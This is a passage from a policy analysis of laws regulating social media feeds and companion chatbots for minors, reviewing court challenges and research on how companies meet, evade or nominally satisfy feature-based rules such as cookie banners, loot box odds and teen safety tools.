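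Some other rules have been less successful in court. The Ninth Circuit blocked the part of SB 976 that hides "like" and share counts by default, according to *California*, an online guide to the state's laws for minors. The court had already blocked the design code's risk assessments in 2024, because they would have made companies give opinions on whether their services expose children to harmful content. NetChoice is challenging a California law that requires mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state can't make companies its "mouthpiece" (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

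These rulings suggest that chatbot rules are safest from legal challenge when they apply regardless of content. SB 1119's limits on memory and session length apply whatever the chatbot is talking about, and Davila let stand a similar one-hour daily limit on minors' default feeds. A rule that turns notifications off by default also applies regardless of what they say, but a company could argue that it restricts speech because a notification is itself a message.

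The rules about what a chatbot may say to a child are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges, because nobody can tell whether a chatbot has broken a ban on, for example, expressing romantic interest without reading its words. New York's law would be especially vulnerable, since most of the features it prohibits are kinds of output. States could borrow Davila's reasoning and argue that a chatbot trained on users' ratings flatters people because they like it, so the flattery also merely reflects their preferences. That argument is weaker for a character whose personality someone wrote deliberately. In Garcia, the judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts have not settled the question.

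SB 1119's risk assessments could also face a legal challenge. California might defend them by showing that they concern a product's safety, not the company's opinion of particular content. If California lost, it would have fewer records of the kind the European Commission is using against TikTok.

Courts may therefore push American lawmakers towards rules on defaults and time limits. Such rules could miss most of the problem, because a chatbot's manner affected users' attachment much more than its memory did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

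### California's limits on addictive feeds

AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 2246, prohibits platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feature". The bill started as a ban on accounts, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) analysed that version in June. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, was among those who persuaded lawmakers to restrict the design instead. Younger teenagers may keep their accounts if the platform removes the features. Otherwise, the platform must delete the accounts and the associated personal information.

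The law names two features, autoplay and addictive feeds. A feed is addictive if it chooses or orders users' posts using information about the viewer. Exceptions in the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), include private messages, search terms that the platform doesn't keep linked to the user, and posts from accounts the user has asked to see. The law doesn't name infinite scroll, so a platform could apparently offer an endless chronological feed of followed accounts. It doesn't name notifications either, although the legislature's findings mention them as a cause of compulsive use.

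A tester could check much of this with two phones, each using an account registered to a 14-year-old. The tester would watch only football videos on one and only make-up videos on the other. If the recommendations then diverge, the platform is probably still personalizing the feed. The tester could also check within seconds whether autoplay is on.

The definition could still make company records relevant. It describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", and then lists the two. California will presumably argue that the list alone decides which features count as addictive. A company could argue that the state must also prove intent and foreseeability for its product, which would require internal documents and make a simple rule slow to enforce. Penalties are up to $50,000 per affected minor for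 a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one.

The legislature also justified the law with internal company documents and research, which its findings cite as evidence that platforms pursued young users' time and knew that some struggled to stop. Many such documents became public through litigation, but on the state's reading, regulators can enforce the rule without them. Chatbot regulators could justify similar rules in the same way if the suits against OpenAI and the FTC's inquiry reveal which features companies rely on to keep people talking.

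Google, Meta and TikTok each sued on November 4, 2026, citing the First Amendment and Section 230. Each challenges the law as applied to its own services, as the Ninth Circuit had recommended in March. Google emphasizes parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the redesign it would need for younger users, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* notes that Davila rejected much the same free-speech arguments in August. But SB 976 lets parents consent to a personalized feed and AB 1709 does not, so Google's argument about parental choice is stronger this time. Meta also told reporters that it uses personalization to show teenagers age-appropriate posts. The experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram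 gives this some support, since users saw more content from untrustworthy sources without the usual ranking.

The law probably doesn't cover a chatbot's replies, because its definition of a feed is limited to media that users generate or share. Whether it covers a companion app's opening screen is less clear. If the app orders characters made by other users based on which ones a 14-year-old has chatted with before, a prosecutor could argue that the menu is an addictive feed. The attorney general can also add features to the list by regulation, in principle including the retention prompts that lawmakers left out.

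## How companies respond when features become a checklist

Since May 2018, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has required websites to get valid consent before they track visitors with cookies, small files that let a site recognize a browser. Refusing must be as easy as accepting, so anyone can check much of a site's compliance by looking for a reject button. Hardly any sites had one four months after the law took effect.

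For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they found a cookie banner throughout the study, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. Their software missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

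Websites can defeat a rule requiring a button to refuse tracking even if they include the button. Some added it but steered visitors towards "accept", and others kept tracking people who had refused. Researchers have measured similar problems in games, social media and app stores.

### Missing and broken features

Britain's video game industry wrote its own rules for loot boxes after the government decided in 2022 to try self-regulation before legislation. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after the rules took effect in July 2024, playing each game for an hour. None of the games with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent before letting a minor buy one. Only 23.5 percent disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and 8.6 percent published the odds for every loot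 box the researchers found.

Apple and the trade body Ukie received evidence of the violations, yet every game that had broken the rules before July was still breaking them months later. Ukie has questioned the motives and methods behind the research, according to mobilegamer.biz. The checks are easy to repeat, so Ukie could test the results itself.

Most of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers also failed when tested. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of safety announcements. They used test accounts to pose as teenagers, parents and adult strangers. They found that 30 features had disappeared or could be bypassed in under three minutes (rated red), 9 worked with serious limitations (yellow), and 8 worked as described (green). In March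 2025, for example, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, although Meta had said its tools prevented this. Meta appears to have fixed the problem later.

Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told RTÉ News that the company disagreed with the methodology. The scoring was strict, since a tool that reduced harm without preventing it could earn yellow at best, but that rule doesn't explain the 30 red ratings. The test did not measure how often teenagers come to harm, and the campaigners who published it want new laws.

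Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University then tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They worked from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The results appear in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*:

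| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Worked, and children could find it | 35 |
| Broken | 22 |
| Broken and hard to find or set up | 12 |
| Working but hard to find or set up | 8 |
| Never appeared, even when testers followed the company's description | 9 |

Meta called this study "fundamentally flawed", as Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*. The testers expected Instagram to ask a teenager to reconsider a bullying comment, but Instagram says this prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. Some features counted as missing may therefore exist. The study also left out parental controls.

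Companies had announced these features themselves, so the tests show how well they keep their promises, which may differ from how well they would obey a law with penalties. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) also found little evidence in platforms' announcements that the features work.

Labels can also be false. Apple and Google have app developers fill in a privacy label, a short summary of the data an app collects. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with what the apps did with users' data. According to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), 67 percent of those apps had labels that did not match. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) notes that the errors particularly concerned user IDs, device IDs and location.

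Android labels had similar problems. The Mozilla Foundation looked at 40 leading apps and found that almost 80 percent had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies. A much larger comparison, *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), found inconsistencies in at least 40 percent of apps on Google's store and no label on about half.

Many of these errors may be honest, because developers misunderstand the categories or forget what third-party code in their app collects. But honest errors mislead regulators as much as deliberate ones do. If chatbot companies had to label what their products remember, the labels would probably need checking against the products.

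### Features that are present but change little

A company can add the required feature but design the screen so that few people use it. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 percent of the cookie banners with a "reject" option used visual nudges towards accepting.

*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes a field experiment on such nudges, in which visitors to a real website saw different consent notices. The position, wording and choices in the notices substantially changed what people did. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1 percent of users would actively agree to third-party cookies if notices followed the GDPR's principle of data protection by default. Most of the consent websites collect therefore seems to depend on how they design the notice.

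Other features do what the rule requires and still have little effect. Chinese law makes game companies publish the odds of winning each loot box reward. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, a survey of players in China, 362 loot box buyers said they had seen the odds. Of these, 72.4 percent said the odds had not changed what they bought, 19.3 percent said they bought fewer loot boxes and 8.3 percent said they bought more. These figures are self-reported and may be wrong. Even so, a tester who confirmed that every game published its odds would learn little about whether players spent less.

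Reminders to take a break have a simpler weakness. Users on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok can "snooze" them and return to the feed. Meta and YouTube told Duffy that the feature is meant to work this way, and that children can't dismiss limits set by their parents.

### Harmful designs that move elsewhere

Websites can also track people without cookies. In browser fingerprinting, a site recognizes a visitor by the combination of details their browser reveals, such as its fonts and screen size. Papadogiannakis and Kourtellis (2021), in *User Tracking in the Post-cookie Era*, measured fingerprinting and the sharing of user IDs between companies. More than 75 percent of the tracking they recorded happened before visitors made a choice or after they rejected all cookies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on tracking, also reports that many sites keep collecting data after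 visitors refuse.

Neither source shows that banner rules caused companies to switch methods, since some sites may have used fingerprinting all along. But a checker who only counted "reject" buttons would give these sites the highest score.

The largest social media companies may be replacing strong protections with weaker ones. Steve Wood counted changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat up to 2024, and protective defaults were the most common kind. He then studied 108 changes at 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. In this later period, the most common changes were tools that someone has to use, such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Another explanation may be that the companies had already changed the most important defaults. An official who counted safety measures would see progress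 in either case.

Evidence that companies replace one harmful design with another is weaker than evidence of missing buttons. To show that a rule caused such a replacement, researchers would need to know what the company would have done without the rule.

### Rules that companies followed

South Korean law has required games to publish loot box odds since March 2024. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the weeks after the law took effect. Ninety had loot boxes, and 84.4 percent of those published odds. *What are the odds?* found that 64 percent of 75 games with loot boxes did so in Britain in 2021, under a rule that Apple set for its own store. Apple takes a commission of 15 to 30 percent on each loot box sale, so it had little financial reason to enforce the rule strictly.

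The South Korean law may explain only part of companies' compliance. The country's industry body had already reported compliance above 90 percent under its voluntary scheme, though it had an interest in a good result. Enforcing the law also takes a lot of staff. The trade publication KoreaGameDesk reports that 27 of the games regulator's 99 employees have monitored 1,255 games since August 2025, or about 46 each, and found 266 violations.

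French websites responded to penalties too. The country's data protection regulator, CNIL, published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and ended a grace period in March 2021, but Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in compliance after either date. At the end of 2021, CNIL sanctioned Google and Meta for not putting a "reject" button next to "accept". By March 2022, 16 percent more French sites complied, and another 22 percent did so by September. One of the researchers, Toubiana, works for CNIL and so has an interest in this finding. Across Europe, compliance was more closely correlated with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of cases (r = 0.42), so guidance may matter more than the French example suggests.

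A law that nobody enforces achieves much less. Belgium declared loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018, but Xiao and Lund report that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them in mid-2022. Belgium's gambling regulator didn't have the staff to police video games.

Some of the most successful features in the social media tests worked without the child having to do anything. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default. TikTok gives American children under 13 a version without search or messaging, which removes the risk instead of filtering it. Instagram's Quiet Mode, which limits notifications overnight, also generally worked. Britain's slot-game rules were also simple, and its regulator found no new games that got around them. These results support California's approach of setting defaults for children, although a default that works as described may still do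 little for their wellbeing.

### What chatbot companies might do

No published study appears to show chatbot companies responding to feature rules in the following ways, so these are predictions.

Companies will probably show the reminders that the law requires and make them easy to dismiss. A chatbot could remind a teenager to take a break every three hours, and the teenager could dismiss each reminder with one tap. ChatGPT's break message already makes continuing the easier choice. Reminders that a chatbot is artificial may also have little effect, since a permanent AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

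Companies may also switch off the feature they call memory but still keep a profile of the user's preferences. SB 1119 allows software to use information that is necessary to enable a child's preferences, and a company might stretch that exception to cover "likes reassurance" or "dislikes being contradicted". The chatbot could still pass a planted-fact test, even though Jain and colleagues found that a short profile made several models much more likely to excuse a user's bad behaviour. ChatGPT's move from a list of saved notes to a summary shows that outsiders can also lose sight of what a product stores.

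An auditor could test for such a profile by its effects. They would use one account to ask for reassurance for two weeks with memory off, then create a second account. On each, they would start a fresh conversation and describe the same quarrel with a friend. If the older account repeatedly got more sympathetic answers, some information probably carried over.

Finally, a company could remove romantic characters from its menu but leave the model's manner unchanged. "Luna, your devoted girlfriend" might be renamed "Assistant" and still tell users how much it missed them. Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to a chatbot by changing only its manner, so much of the attachment could remain after the characters are removed. Tests of small models by Shah and colleagues suggest that removing a character could even make a chatbot more agreeable.

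### Remedies and their costs

Regulators can test how a product behaves as well as check its settings. This is how *Lalaine* exposed false privacy labels and De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative goodbyes. This remedy has more evidence behind it than the others. The rarer a behaviour is, the more conversations testers need to see it.

Testers can also vary their questions and test without notice, so that companies can't prepare for a known test. Instagram had publicized that it blocked "#edrecovery", a hashtag that led to content about eating disorders. When Fairplay's testers typed only "#edrecov", the app suggested alternatives that led to similar content. A tester who tried only the blocked hashtag would have passed the feature. Results from different questions are harder to compare over time, so a regulator could keep half the questions fixed and replace the rest for each test.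 Nobody seems to have run announced and unannounced tests on the same product, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Measuring outcomes, such as teenagers' sleep or their reliance on a chatbot, is the most direct way to discover that companies are obeying a useless rule, but it is slow and expensive. Xiao and Park note that no country tested whether publishing loot box odds reduces harm before requiring it. They want such laws to fund independent research and require companies to provide data. Fairplay suggests asking platforms what share of teenagers saw unwanted sexual or self-harm content in the past seven days. Companies could influence such a survey by choosing whom to ask, so someone else should select the sample.

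Another proposal is to test safety features on the people who are supposed to use them. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a March hearing, discussed why controls for minors can fail. SB 1119 now requires companies to test their parental-control screens on children and parents. Such tests should catch features that are hard to find. In the four-platform study, 20 of the 86 features were too hard for children to find or set up. On Instagram, a teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to review 50 switches on 10 screens.

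Watching a few dozen families use a settings page is fairly cheap, though researchers need parents' consent and have to protect the children's privacy. The tests need to measure what people can do, not how they feel. YouTube defended its parental tools by saying that 84 percent of parents who had used them felt more confident about their child's safety, but parents could feel confident about a filter that doesn't work.

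Incident reports can alert regulators to dangers that no checklist covers, such as bad advice about epilepsy medication, but they are a poor way to measure how common a harm is. According to Fairplay, Meta estimated that fewer than 1 percent of Instagram users report harmful experiences, and that only 2 percent of those who report get help. If regulators ranked companies by the number of reports, a company with an easy reporting button would look worse than one that hid its button. For chatbots, checking a report would also mean reading a private conversation.

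Complaints at least prompt companies to fix specific faults. Dimova and colleagues report that the privacy group noyb complained about the cookie banners on 500 websites in May 2021, and 42 percent of the sites had corrected them by August.

A broad legal duty can cover designs that a specific rule leaves out. South Korea's consumer protection regulator fined the game company Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) in January 2024, before the country's law on odds took effect, for deliberately publishing false odds in *Maple Story*. Internal documents showed the deception. The law firm Shin & Kim describes another case in which a company displayed item odds as "X or less" while its software set them to "less than X". An inspector who checked only whether odds were published would have passed both games.

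European regulators have also used outside tests to support a case under a broad duty. When the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta's autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, it cited tests in which 66 percent of Instagram's youth safety tools failed, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*.

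Broad duties are slow to enforce and legally uncertain. Nexon, for example, was fined many years after its misconduct. In the United States, a court may also block a duty that is too vague for companies to follow, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's ban on designs that are "materially detrimental" to children.

### The case for an imperfect rule

All these remedies make regulation slower or more expensive, and a regulator with ten employees can't adopt them all. The best argument for simple feature rules is that better measures don't protect anyone if the regulator can't apply them.

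Suppose a ban on default notifications would prevent 10 percent of a certain harm if every company obeyed, and companies with 84 percent of users obey. If the harm is spread evenly among users, the ban prevents 8.4 percent. A duty not to foster emotional dependence might prevent 40 percent if every company obeyed, but if the regulator can enforce it only against companies with 10 percent of users, it prevents 4 percent. The regulator would have to enforce the duty against companies with more than 21 percent of users for it to prevent more harm than the ban.

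The example assumes that notifications cause some of the harm. If they don't, the ban prevents nothing, however well companies obey it. It also assumes that companies don't replace notifications with something else. If the replacement did half as much damage, the ban would still prevent 4.2 percent. If it did more damage than notifications did, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law, users would be worse off.

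Simple rules can also make parents and players less careful. Xiao and Park warn that people may take more risks if they wrongly believe a rule protects them. A regulator could reduce this danger by not overstating what a rule does, for example by telling parents that notifications are off rather than that the chatbot is safe.

A simple rule is also easier to correct. If a tester finds that companies have replaced push notifications with daily emails, lawmakers can add emails to the list. California's attorney general already has this kind of power over addictive feeds. But a regulator that only inspects the notification setting would miss the emails, so someone has to check what companies do instead.
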